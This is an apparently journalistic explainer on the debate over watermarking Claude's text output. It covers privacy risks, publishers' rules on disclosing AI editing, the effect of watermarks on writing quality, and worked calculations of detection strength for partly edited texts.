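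Supporters of marking, such as Mowshowitz, expect most cheats to be lazy, but nobody has published figures that would settle this. Goedecke doubts that supporters have much to gain from marking or opponents much to fear, because lazy cheats' writing usually gives them away already, and a suspicious reader could always have pasted a careful cheat's text into Pangram. He is probably too confident about lazy cheats, since graders in the Reading study missed 94% of the AI-written answers. On cheats who paraphrase, Anthropic says it is arguable whether text is still AI-generated once someone has replaced every word. The ideas survive a paraphrase, though, so this argument is weaker for them than for the wording.

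Honest users face extra work as well as false accusations. In *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers*, Meyer applies a model's corrections by hand so that his text stays unmarked. He regards that extra work as a sign of a faulty measurement, since his way of writing had caused no problem before. People who need the most help with their sentences, including many who write in a second language, have the most to lose.

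### Whether a mark can identify a person

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected on privacy grounds. The Next Web quotes him as writing that the issue is "data retention and your right to private thoughts free of a digital trail". Part of that trail exists without a watermark. An AI company receives every prompt a user sends to its chatbot, and Stanford researchers found that all six American developers they reviewed used customers' chats for training by default. Some kept them indefinitely. A watermark adds a trace that stays in the text after it leaves the company's servers.

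How much a watermark reveals depends on its design. The published SynthID-Text mark is zero-bit, meaning it carries no message, but a multi-bit mark could contain an account number. Nemecek and colleagues explain that the message determines which key or which division of the vocabulary the program uses, and the detector recovers the message by finding which one fits the text. A 19-bit message could number about 524,000 accounts.

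A company could also identify customers with a zero-bit mark by giving each customer a separate key. The text would contain no code, but the company could test a leaked memo against every key to see which one matched.

Tracing a text to one customer would take only about twice as much text as detecting a mark. Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, according to 凤凰网科技. Suppose each had its own key for a green-list mark. At the usual threshold of z > 4, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts pass, so a memo would match about nine customers' keys by chance. Raising the threshold to about 5.8 would cut the risk of any chance match to roughly 1 in 1,000. Because z grows with the square root of the length, Anthropic would need (5.8/4)² ≈ 2.1 times as much text. If 60% of the tokens were green, that would be about 840 tokens instead of 400. Claude's mark uses a different method,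 but its evidence also builds up with length, so the same reasoning applies.

Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about users, their organisations or their chats, and the published method is consistent with this. The company also says that the mark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and outside inspections so far support this.

The denial about identity is much harder to check. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no external test can distinguish one shared key from a separate key for each customer. An outsider might partly test this by sending the same prompt many times from two accounts, since a shared key should make both sets of answers favour the same words. But the result would be less clear if the company varied the randomness to keep its answers diverse. Critics therefore can't prove their suspicion, and Anthropic can't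 disprove it by publishing more text.

Nemecek and colleagues propose that an accredited auditor check how many keys exist, whether customers share them and who holds them. They also want companies to publish their watermark settings, which would not reveal the key. These measures would address an objection to secrecy without ending watermarking. Banning announced marks would not remove the risk of hidden ones. In 2025, some users suspected covert marking when they found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output. OpenAI said the characters were a by-product of training.

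Even a true zero-bit watermark, which encodes nothing about the user, can help identify someone. If an official leaks a memo that she had Claude shorten, investigators would learn from a positive test which company to approach, and the company might still have the conversation in its records. Promptly deleting her chats or strictly limiting who may run the detector would protect her, but auditing the keys would not.

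### Anonymous and private writing

Civil-liberties groups have studied this danger most closely for C2PA, the signed metadata that programs attach to files. WITNESS, a group that defends human rights through video, generally supports rules on AI transparency. Its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines how such records could expose journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), about thirty experts reviewed the report, which contains seven scenarios.

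Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells several of the scenarios. In one, a documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs her editing software. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, with her name still in the file. She has not used AI. A zero-bit text watermark could not expose her this way because it cannot carry a name.

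In another scenario, closer to text watermarking, a human rights organisation removes its name from footage of war crimes, but the metadata still shows which tool signed the file. A hostile government identifies the organisation because it openly uses the same tool for less dangerous work and few others in the region do. A text watermark also identifies the tool used. This would reveal little about who wrote a text in a city where a million people use Claude, but it might reveal a good deal in a small ministry with three accounts.

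WITNESS also warns that governments could require people to attach their identity before they publish. The C2PA standard does not forbid this, and World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reviews ways to connect commercial and government identity systems to it. Text marks could also come to identify people, because once every large provider marks its output, a government would only have to order a change in the keys. This is a prediction, and nobody has reported such an order for text.

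Checking can expose the reader as well. According to WITNESS, software that verifies a file may contact an outside server, which records who checked what and when. A reader who checks for a text watermark with a company's online detector has to send the company the passage, so a journalist checking a confidential document would be sharing it with the company.

Writers who need anonymity also have a good reason to use a model, since it can disguise habits of phrasing that might give them away. A zero-bit watermark shows only that they used a model, but a watermark with a separate key for each customer would identify them. Techdirt does not conclude from these dangers that watermarks are inherently bad, and WITNESS calls provenance tools increasingly necessary. Both want protections built in before the law makes the tools universal.

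Gruber makes a different complaint about private writing. Claude marks even conversations that only the user will read, and he finds it "patently offensive" that anything other than his needs should affect text written for him. A supporter can answer that a mark nobody tests for exposes nothing. That deals with the privacy worry, but Gruber objects to the company compromising his text for another purpose, and he would object even if the mark were perfectly anonymous.

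### No way to switch it off

Much of the anger in August was about having no choice. Policy Circle points out that no Claude plan, free or paid, lets a customer turn the watermark off. Gizmodo quotes a user who asked why someone outside the EU should have paid-for work marked at all. The United Nations University notes that the legal duty covers only AI systems used within the EU and that Anthropic chose to go further. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit marking by region.

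Marking by region would satisfy that user, but Padolsey's objection would still apply to everyone in Europe. An off switch would satisfy nearly all the critics, but it would defeat the purpose of marking by default, because the company can't tell from the request whether it comes from an author who wants a clean manuscript or a student who wants to hide a generated essay.

Gruber also objects to the terms that come with the mark. According to a summary he quotes from the newsletter Stratechery, the EU's code requires providers to prohibit users from removing watermarks. He argues that because the mark consists of word choices, a literal reading would forbid people to reword what Claude gives them. A company would be unlikely to enforce that against someone revising her own report, but she would have to rely on the company not to apply the rule literally.

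Edwards, at CREATe, has little sympathy with attempts to strip the mark and considers Anthropic's system a good-faith effort to comply with the law. She advises anyone whose reputation could not survive a Claude watermark to avoid using Claude, even for part of the work. A novelist can follow that advice by hiring an editor, but it is much less useful to an employee whose company has chosen Claude for her, or to a writer who can't afford a translator.

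## The case for treating editing differently from writing

A novelist who hires an editor is still the author of her book. Some people in the dispute over watermarks would apply the same reasoning to a writer who uses a language model to edit. They want readers to be able to recognise machine-written text, but they don't think help with a person's own text should count as machine authorship.

Bologa's article for CEPA gives an example similar to that of the researcher with the polished paper. An analyst spends a week researching a report and then asks a model to make her English sound natural. Bologa worries that the analyst's employer will take a positive watermark test to mean that the analyst didn't write the report.

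Even if she were treated like the novelist, she would sometimes have to disclose the help. STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, notes in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) that publishers often want authors to declare human assistance too, including professional language editing.

### Leaving edits unmarked

One way to protect the analyst is to exempt editing tools from the duty to mark, as EU law does for systems that assist with standard editing. This exemption is easy to apply to a grammar checker that does nothing else. But a chatbot uses the same model to correct commas and write essays, so its provider would need a way to distinguish editing from writing.

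The provider could compare the user's text with the model's version and leave off the watermark if, say, no more than 5% of the words had changed. But the watermark goes in as the model writes, so the program would have to produce an unmarked version first, measure the changes, and write the passage again with the watermark if too many words had changed.

A student might try to exploit an exemption for editing by pasting in a generated essay and asking for corrections, but he would gain little. In SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so replacing one token changes at most five scores. Ten replacements in a 200-token passage would leave at least 150 of the original scores intact. If the essay came from a model that doesn't watermark its text, there is no watermark to remove.

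An exemption this narrow is fairly safe, but it does little for the analyst. Light corrections leave almost no watermark even without the exemption, and rephrasing and translation change far more than 5% of the words, so it wouldn't cover them.

The other option is to let customers switch marking on, as OpenAI does for businesses that use its API outside the EU. A business knows what its product is for, so a company that sells a grammar app could leave the mark off, while one that generates product descriptions could turn it on. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests that a mark may help a business verify work from a vendor or an employee. An optional mark is mainly useful in cases like this, where the parties have agreed to use one.

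### What publishers ask authors to declare

Academic publishers have had to distinguish editing from writing in their rules, which rely on authors' declarations instead of watermarks. In 2023, STM advised that authors need not disclose using automated tools to refine their language. Springer Nature had a similar exemption until recently. Enago's *Springer AI Guidelines*, a summary last updated on 30 March 2026, says authors did not have to declare AI copy-editing for readability, grammar, style or tone, even if it changed their wording.

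Springer Nature has since dropped that exemption. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), dated August, sorts uses of AI by risk. Polishing the language is rated green, "extensive copy editing or writing support" is amber, and presenting AI-generated conclusions as a person's own is red. For green uses, it says only that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency", which makes disclosure sound optional. The publisher's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* is clearer and says authors should declare AI-assisted copy-editing.

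Elsevier still has an exemption, but a smaller one. Its *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, lets authors check grammar, spelling and punctuation without a declaration, but says they should disclose "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". Zhang (2026) explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* that Elsevier wants readers to be able to see where AI played "a meaningful role". De Gruyter Brill exempts more, including simple copy-editing, while John Benjamins' *AI Policy* has no exemption for editing.

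| Publisher | No declaration needed | Declaration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | No exemption for copy-editing | AI copy-editing and any fuller help with the text |
| Elsevier | Basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation | Substantive changes to sentences or organisation; translation |
| De Gruyter Brill | Simple proofreading and copy-editing | AI output that contributed significantly to any part |
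| John Benjamins | No exemption for editing | Any AI tool used in the research or preparation |

A researcher who asks a chatbot to make her English more natural would have to declare that at Springer Nature and John Benjamins. At Elsevier, the requirement depends on whether the model restructured her sentences, and at De Gruyter Brill, on whether her request counts as simple copy-editing. If one journal rejects her paper and she sends it to another, she may have to describe the same help differently.

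Medical journals also tend to favour declaring all AI use. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), says authors should disclose which tool they used and why, even for editing. JMIR Publications (2023), which publishes digital-health journals, amended its policy in October 2026 to collect this information through a separate question at submission and publish the answer.

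A declaration can be short. In Elsevier's template, authors name the tool, give their reason for using it and state that they reviewed the result and take responsibility for it. An editor can learn what the model did from a reason such as "to improve the English", but not from a watermark score. Elsevier exempts specialist assistive technology that disabled people use only for accessibility. But a writer with dyslexia who uses an ordinary chatbot for the same purpose would apparently still have to declare it.

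The preprint *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing* criticises three psychology publishers for relying on a distinction between "assistive" and "generative" AI. It proposes sorting uses by how much they contribute to the scientific record and how much they endanger confidentiality. That makes more sense than sorting by product, since the same chatbot can do both assistive and generative work. STM's classification was not meant to harmonise publishers' rules, but Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens* reports that a wider effort to standardise disclosure has begun.

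### Translation, tone and bullet points

When a text is translated, its author has already decided what it will say. STM classifies translation separately from language correction and drafting. Elsevier wants authors to disclose translation and have the result checked by someone who understands both languages and the science.

Exempting translations from watermarking would be risky. A student could ask a model to write an essay in Polish and then have it translated into English, and the English essay would carry no mark. The translation provider can't solve this by checking the Polish text for its own mark, because another company's model could have written it.

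Rewriting for tone can change the meaning with far fewer edits. Suppose a draft reads "the treatment may have reduced pain in some patients", and the author asks for a more confident tone. A model might return "the treatment reduced pain", which is only five words shorter but makes a much stronger claim. A rule that counts changed words would classify this as light editing. Springer Nature's framework handles it better, because its amber category includes uses of AI that may influence interpretation, framing or emphasis.

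Under the framework, a green use is one where the AI is not expected to introduce "new intellectual content" and its work is likely to be reversible and verifiable. An author can check this by comparing the edited text with the original sentence by sentence and restoring any claim the model changed. This takes time, and an author who needed help because her English is weak may miss a small shift in meaning.

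Expanding bullet points into prose usually counts as writing rather than editing. STM's drafting category includes using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text". If a researcher types "small sample, noisy results" and gets back a paragraph on why the sample was small and how that affected the findings, the model has added explanations that were not in her notes. Elsevier lists generating sections "without genuine intellectual contribution from the author" among inappropriate uses of AI.

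But another researcher might write two pages of bullet points, with every claim, figure and qualification in order, and use the model only to join them into sentences, which is closer to translation. The length of the notes gives a rough idea of who supplied the content, but an editor would have to see the notes to judge.

### Whether anyone can enforce the line

Critics of marking can object that nobody can enforce a line between editing and writing, because AI could have produced the same finished paragraph from a rough draft or a one-line request. Editors mostly have to rely on what authors tell them, and ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns that authors may not disclose AI use even when asked.

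Authors' record on disclosure so far supports the objection. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI to prepare manuscripts they submitted to journals. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates of AI use in biomedical papers in 2025 were many times higher. The figures cover different manuscripts, so they don't give an exact rate of concealment, but the summary also describes underreporting as likely.

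At the JAMA Network's medical journals, 68% of disclosed AI uses were for correcting or refining language. An exemption for editing could therefore remove most of the declarations readers now see. That would save honest authors some work but also make a watermark harder to interpret.

A hypothetical journal receives 1,000 papers. A model has polished 600 of them and written most of the text in each of another 50, whose authors conceal the model's use. The journal's watermark detector flags half of the polished papers and all of the generated ones.

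If polishing needs no declaration, the editors have 350 flagged papers with no explanation, and only 50 of those (14%) are generated. If nine in ten authors who polished their papers declare it, 80 flagged papers remain unexplained, and 50 of those (63%) are generated. If only one in ten declares it, the share is 16%, hardly better than with no rule. Declarations can therefore protect assisted writers from suspicion, but only if most of them make one.

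Supporters of marking worry instead that the exemption leaves a loophole. An author could have a model write a paper, ask it to polish the result and declare only the polishing. An honest author could also end up with a mostly machine-written text through many small edits. If each of ten rounds replaces a random fifth of the words, about 11% of the original wording remains (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), even though each round on its own looked like editing. A workable rule would have to compare the finished text with the author's first draft, which the author would need to have kept.

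### Drafts and edit histories

Elsevier advises authors to keep this kind of record. It suggests saving the tool's logs, the prompts and the generated text, along with tracked changes or annotated drafts that show how the author reviewed the text. It says authors should be able to provide these records if an editor asks. De Gruyter Brill also tells authors to document which AI tools they use and how.

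If the analyst's employer doubts that she wrote the report, she can show the notes from her week of research, the first draft, and the version the model returned. These records may also help with copyright in the United States. ArentFox Schiff recommends documenting the creative process because applicants have to disclose AI-generated content and describe what the human author contributed.

A determined cheat could fake drafts and version histories by asking a model for a rough draft and several "revisions", or by retyping a generated text with pauses and mistakes. This takes more effort than pasting in an answer, which should still deter some people. The bigger problem is that a missing history is very weak evidence of cheating. Many honest writers overwrite their files, and a student who threw her drafts away can't recreate them if a teacher asks for them only after a detector has flagged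 her essay.

Sharing a full chat log can also compromise the writer's privacy, since the log may contain abandoned ideas, confidential data or questions the writer would rather nobody saw. An editor who needs to know whether a model wrote the discussion section could first ask for drafts of that section.

### Certificates for human writing

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, certifies books written by people rather than labelling AI-generated ones. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, authors must verify their identity, register each title and sign an agreement that the text contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material. Non-members pay $10 per title. The Guild agrees that AI-generated books should be the ones labelled, and offers the certificate while it campaigns for a law requiring that.

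The Guild lets authors use ordinary spelling and grammar tools that suggest changes to single words, but a book is ineligible for its certificate if AI rewrote full sentences. A novelist who wrote every scene but had a model rewrite her awkward English sentences therefore can't get the certificate. The rules for translations are more flexible. The Guild treats a translation as a separate work, and the mark must make clear whether it applies to the original, the translation or both. A human-written novel could keep its certificate for the original even if a model translated it.

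The Authors Guild has also become less tolerant of AI help with ideas. When it launched its certificate scheme, it said that using AI for research or brainstorming did not disqualify a book. It now accepts brainstorming and outlining only "at a very high level", and says that using AI to develop characters and plot goes against the spirit of the certificate, even if none of the model's words appear in the book.

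The Guild does not test the books, because it knows of no reliable way to do so. A memoirist writing in Fortune (2026) describes the scheme as running on the honor system. The Guild rejects that description and points out that publishers rely on similar promises whenever they sign an author. A false claim can lead to damages for breach of the licence and trademark infringement, which gives authors a reason to be honest. But somebody still has to find evidence that a particular book broke the rules.

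The memoirist openly uses Claude and keeps plain-text records of the work. At the IBPA Awards, which did not restrict AI-assisted books, three judges read the disclosure and the finished book and gave it a medal. Foreword's awards barred AI-generated content, so the memoirist never entered. Jane Friedman, a commentator on the publishing business, would rather leave such choices to writers and "judge based on output, not process". Judging by output is a reasonable way to award a book prize, but it would not help a teacher who needs to know what a student can do alone.

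## Does a watermark make the writing worse?

A writer who lets a model edit her sentences may also worry that the watermark will make them worse. In his August essay on Daring Fireball, John Gruber argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" express the same general idea, but a careful writer might want only one of them. Gruber wants a model to pick the most precise word every time. If it sometimes picks another word to fit a secret key, he reasons, the text must get worse, and only the degree is in question.

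Aaronson replied that there is no single best text for a watermark to spoil. A language model picks its words at random, so its answer is one sample from an enormous "cloud" of possible texts, all about equally good. If the random numbers come from a key, the user gets a different sample from the same cloud. In the comments under his post, Aaronson called Gruber an "ignoramus" on the subject.

In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber conceded that models choose words at random and that always taking the most likely word makes prose worse. But he still thought a watermark was highly likely to reduce quality, because ordinary randomness is meant to improve the prose and the key's randomness serves another purpose. He said he was open to being proven wrong and asked for examples.

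The purpose of a random number doesn't affect which word it selects, so this argument fails if the key doesn't change the odds of each word. But some watermarks change the odds, and Gruber had reason to think Claude's was one of them. A commenter on Aaronson's blog traced Gruber's account to James Padolsey's interactive explanation, which demonstrates a green list. Gruber also quoted Google's statement that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores".

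### Three words and two kinds of watermark

Suppose a model is rewriting a sentence about a man who accepts an offer, and it must choose the verb in "He ___ at the chance". It gives "jumped" a probability of 60%, "leaped" 30% and "grabbed" 10%.

In the simplest version of Google's tournament, the program draws two words from those probabilities and the key decides between them. "Leaped" can win in three ways:

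- Both draws are "leaped", which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- It meets "jumped", with a probability of 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36. Across different contexts, the key favours each word equally often, so "leaped" wins half of these matches, or 0.18.
- It meets "grabbed", with a probability of 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06, and again wins half, or 0.03.

These add up to 0.30, the probability the model originally gave "leaped". The same is true for any word, since p² + p(1 − p) = p, and further rounds don't change the result.

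The key does shift the odds at each point in the text. If "leaped" scores 1 there and the other two words score 0, it wins whenever the program draws it at least once, which happens 51% of the time. After different preceding words, "leaped" may score 0 while the others score 1, and its chance of winning falls to 9%. The two chances average 30%.

The shifts from a green list don't cancel out in this way. With half the vocabulary on the list and a boost of δ = 2, the program multiplies each green word's probability by about 7.4, then rescales all the probabilities. "Jumped" loses more probability when it is red than it gains when it is green, because a word that starts at 60% has less room to rise.

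| Word | No watermark | Tournament, only "leaped" scores 1 | Tournament, average | Green list, only "leaped" green | Green list, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jumped | 60% | 42% | 60% | 21% | 54% |
| leaped | 30% | 51% | 30% | 76% | 33% |
| grabbed | 10% | 7% | 10% | 3% | 13% |

A green list lowers the quality of writing to the extent that the model's favourite words are the better ones. Suppose an editor gives "jumped" 10 points, "leaped" 7 and "grabbed" 4. The average score is 8.5 without a watermark, 8.5 with the tournament and 8.2 with the green list. If she instead gives "leaped" 10 and "jumped" 7, the average is about 7.6 in all three cases.

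The software developer Daniel Jalkut defends watermarks more broadly in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*. He argues that all the candidate words are acceptable to the model, so favouring one over another is as likely to improve the writing as to harm it. His argument holds for the tournament, but it holds for a green list only if the likelier words are no better than the rest.

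Even a watermark that changes the odds of each word being chosen can improve the writing in some ways. *Look It Up* (2026) tested one that raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the words are to a language model. The watermarked text had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition, and another model rated it slightly more authentic.

### Asking for another version

A non-distortionary watermark does reduce variety across repeated answers. In the example, two answers from an unmarked model would use the same verb 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Under Aaronson's rule with a fixed key, the same preceding words always lead to the same choice. A repeated prompt then returns an identical answer, as *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

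That matters to a writer who keeps asking until she likes the result. If she wants "leaped", she has a 30% chance of getting it in one answer, with or without the watermark. If she asks an unmarked model three times, she has about a 66% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.7³), but with Aaronson's rule and an unchanged context, her chance stays at 30%.

Google's tournament loses less variety because the program draws new candidates each time. One round raises the chance that two answers agree from 46% to about 51%, and each further round adds a little to it. Google's researchers acknowledge that watermarked answers to the same prompt are more alike, in a passage from their paper's supplement quoted in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026). They add that this could lower the overall quality of a system that generates many responses and selects the best.

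Keyvan argues that a person who presses "retry" until a sentence sounds right is doing the same thing. He cites a small test by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who ran SynthID-Text on an open model and asked it five times to describe a trip to a coastal town. Four of the five watermarked answers began almost identically, while three of the unmarked ones began in different ways. Five answers are too few to measure the loss, but the result fits Google's own finding. Keyvan also points out that some people ask a question several times to see whether the answers agree. Agreement is weaker evidence when the same key has influenced every answer.

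Designers can reduce this loss but can't eliminate it. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark as using up part of each token's entropy, and states that a distortion-free scheme can get no more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. The choice among the three verbs has about 1.3 bits of entropy. If the key uses a fifth of that, each such choice yields at most 0.26 bits of evidence, so a detector would need roughly 40 of them to bring the probability of a chance match down to one in a thousand. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), OpenAI's textGrain method sets this fraction explicitly, as an "entropy budget". A larger budget makes the watermark easier to detect but also makes repeated answers more alike.

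### Whether readers notice

In the largest test, Dathathri and colleagues compared user feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some with the non-distortionary SynthID-Text watermark and some without. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Gruber calls these data worthless for judging prose. If a chatbot tells him its favourite fruits are "mango and bananas" when "mango and pineapple" would have been better, he won't press thumbs-down over the word choice. He also suspects that people are less likely to notice a small loss of quality in Gemini because its prose is already second-rate.

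He is right that the buttons are a crude measure. The rates cover only responses that users chose to rate, and the average could hide harm to a small group of them. If 1% of the rated responses involved careful prose, and the watermark raised the thumbs-down rate among them by one percentage point, the overall rate would rise by only 0.01 points. The test is much better evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably damage ordinary chatbot answers than that it doesn't damage careful prose. Google also built the watermark it was testing, and Nemecek and colleagues note that it published only aggregate results, which outsiders can't check.

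Asking people to compare two texts directly is a more sensitive test. Sander and colleagues at Meta did this with their own non-distortionary watermark, using 6,000 pairs of answers in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three native-level readers with postgraduate education judged each pair without knowing which answer had the watermark. By majority vote, 79% of the pairs were ties, and readers preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620. The net difference was 0.4% in favour of the watermark (90% confidence interval −0.6% to +1.4%).

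Unmarked answers won more often only in English, by 146 to 124 with 1,730 ties, a gap that could easily be chance. These readers compared answers to general questions, so they had no meaning or tone of their own to protect. A study for the European Commission (2026) also concluded that the marking methods it examined do not significantly lower text quality.

### Early losses under green lists

Earlier research gave users more reason to worry. In *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2024) tested three green-list watermarks on LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B and OPT 6.8B, all small models by current standards. For the main test, they set the watermark strength so that a detector would catch 75% of watermarked 50-token passages while wrongly flagging 1% of unwatermarked ones. That requires a strong watermark, because 50 tokens is only a few sentences.

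They measured how much of its advantage over random guessing each model lost. If a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and guessing would get 50%, losing 20% of that 30-point advantage brings it down to 74%.

| Task | Typical loss |
|---|---|
| Sorting into fixed categories, such as yes or no | 10–20% |
| Multiple-choice questions | About 7% |
| Short answers | 10–15% |
| Translation | 5–15% |

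Fixed-category questions lost more than multiple-choice questions because their answers were single words, each either green or red. The multiple-choice answers averaged 17 words in one set and 34 in the other, so each had a similar mix of green and red, and the watermark often left the model's ranking of them unchanged. The fixed-category questions also all ended with the same words, such as "Answer:", so a given key coloured the labels the same way each time. If "no" was green and "yes" was red, the model leaned towards "no" on every question. About 19% of possible keys reduced OPT to guessing on one set of yes-or-no questions.

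Translation is the tested task closest to assisted writing, and its scores fell by 5–10% under the original green list. The scoring method counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, so some of the loss could come from acceptable synonyms. The study is now mainly of historical interest because Google and Anthropic use non-distortionary methods, but it shows that Gruber's complaint has a basis for watermarks that change the odds.

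### The same models with and without the watermark

Nemecek and colleagues ran the comparison that comes closest to settling the August dispute. In September 2026, they published tests of the public version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary setting, on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated one watermarked answer and one unmarked answer from the same random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. They also generated a second unmarked answer from a different seed, to see how much two unmarked answers differ.

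Before running the tests, the researchers defined "no meaningful difference" as a change in perplexity of at most 5% and a win rate between 45% and 55% when another model compared the answers blind. The prose was well within both limits.

| Prose measure | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed alone | 0.0% | +1.5% |
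| Win rate of the watermarked answer | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Similarity in meaning, watermarked and unmarked | 0.946 | 0.927 |
| Similarity in meaning, two unmarked answers | 0.945 | 0.928 |

A watermarked answer was therefore about as close to an unmarked one as two unmarked answers were to each other. With Llama, changing the seed affected perplexity more than adding the watermark did. This is what we would expect if Aaronson's argument is right. But the judge was a model, and a human editor might be stricter about tone.

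Nemecek and colleagues also tested code, which many of the angry users had expected watermarking to harm most. They gave each model 364 programming problems and ten attempts at each. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of the watermarked programs passed, compared with 63.8% of the unmarked ones. That 3.1-point drop was statistically significant, and changing the seed produced no comparable difference.

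One possible explanation for the loss is that the watermark leaves the probabilities unchanged only on average over many keys, so a particular key can by chance lower scores on a particular set of problems. Sander and colleagues also saw code scores fall by about two points with their watermark on a larger model. On one of their two coding tests, every program that failed only with the watermark lacked a line importing a standard component. When they repeated some of their tests with different seeds and keys, the differences with the watermark were no larger than those caused by changing the seeds and keys alone.

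The watermark was also very hard to detect in code. Nemecek and colleagues measured how often the detector scored a random watermarked text above a random unmarked one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For full-length prose, it did so 78% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Llama, but for code only 55% and 57%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens. For code, weak detection is therefore a bigger problem for the provider, which has to make its output detectable, than the small loss of quality is for the user.

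### Editing careful prose

Gruber thinks good prose resembles code because exact wording matters in both. But a watermark affects word choice most where the model gives several words similar probabilities, so it can change very little when a writer asks only for corrections. If she asks for a rewrite, "jumped" and "leaped" may be about equally probable, and the watermark could favor the one she would reject.

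Most of that risk comes from using a model at all. If only "leaped" will do, the model in the example chooses the wrong word 70% of the time, with or without a non-distortionary watermark, so she has to check its wording either way. But if she rejects "jumped" and asks again, the watermark makes her more likely to get the same word back. Changing the few words just before the verb would produce a new random draw.

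Few experiments resemble this kind of editing. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking with Language Model Rephrasing*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues had models rephrase existing text to add a watermark. They report that Wikipedia articles and books kept their meaning well, but that code was harder. A paraphrase can keep the meaning and still lose the tone, as Gruber's two sentences about the chance and the opportunity illustrate.

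The effect of Claude's watermark on such work is still uncertain. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had released matched outputs from a deployed system, and that outsiders don't know the strength or exact settings of Claude's watermark. The settings matter because, with three words in each match instead of two, even a single round of the tournament would lower the chance of "jumped" from 60% to about 58%.

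A useful test would be to have the deployed model edit writers' own drafts, each several times with the watermark and several times without it, and have experienced editors compare the results blind. Comparing the repeated versions of each draft would also show how much variety the writers lose. Claude's users can't run this test because they can't turn the watermark off, but OpenAI's API customers outside the EU may be able to.

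## Can a watermark tell editing from writing?

A watermark detector measures how closely the words of a finished text match the key, without access to the draft or the instructions the model worked from. Proofreading a short text usually leaves too few matches to notice, so a detector can often tell a proofread text from a fully generated one. But Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

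### The words a model chooses

Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), an interactive guide, picks out 8 words in a 55-word paragraph where a similar word could have worked. In the watermarked version, 7 of the 8 match the key, compared with 4 of the 8 by chance in ordinary text. These numbers are illustrative, but they help explain what happens when a model edits a person's work.

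Suppose a person wrote the paragraph and Claude replaced two of the eight words. Her six remaining words would produce three matches on average, and Claude's two would produce about 1.75. The total of 4.75 is barely above the 4 expected by chance, so nobody could tell from this paragraph that Claude had edited it.

Proofreading often leaves even less, because many errors have only one possible correction. But if she asks for a proofread and Claude rewrites half her sentences, those sentences can carry the watermark.

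The radio host Erick Erickson said that he had replaced Grammarly with Claude for proofreading and that his own writing would now carry a watermark. GeekWire responded that it might not if Claude made only minor changes, such as punctuation. But if someone has Claude condense her memo, the result is watermarked even though the ideas are all hers.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications teams that a press release could pick up an AI signature if they used Claude to clean it up, translate it or format it. The strength of the watermark would vary widely across these tasks, from a full watermark in a translation to almost none in a release that Claude only formats.

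### The score for a mixed text

The green-list test can put numbers on these differences. Let T be the number of tokens and f the share that the model chose. Half the vocabulary is green, so the person's tokens are green 50% of the time by chance. Suppose the model's tokens are green 70% of the time. The expected number of green tokens is:

0.7fT + 0.5(1 − f)T = 0.5T + 0.2fT

The surplus over chance is 0.2fT, and the standard deviation is √T/2. Dividing one by the other gives:

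expected z = 0.4 · f · √T

| Length of text | Model chose 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 500 tokens | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.9 | 3.6 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| 20,000 tokens | 2.8 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 56.6 |

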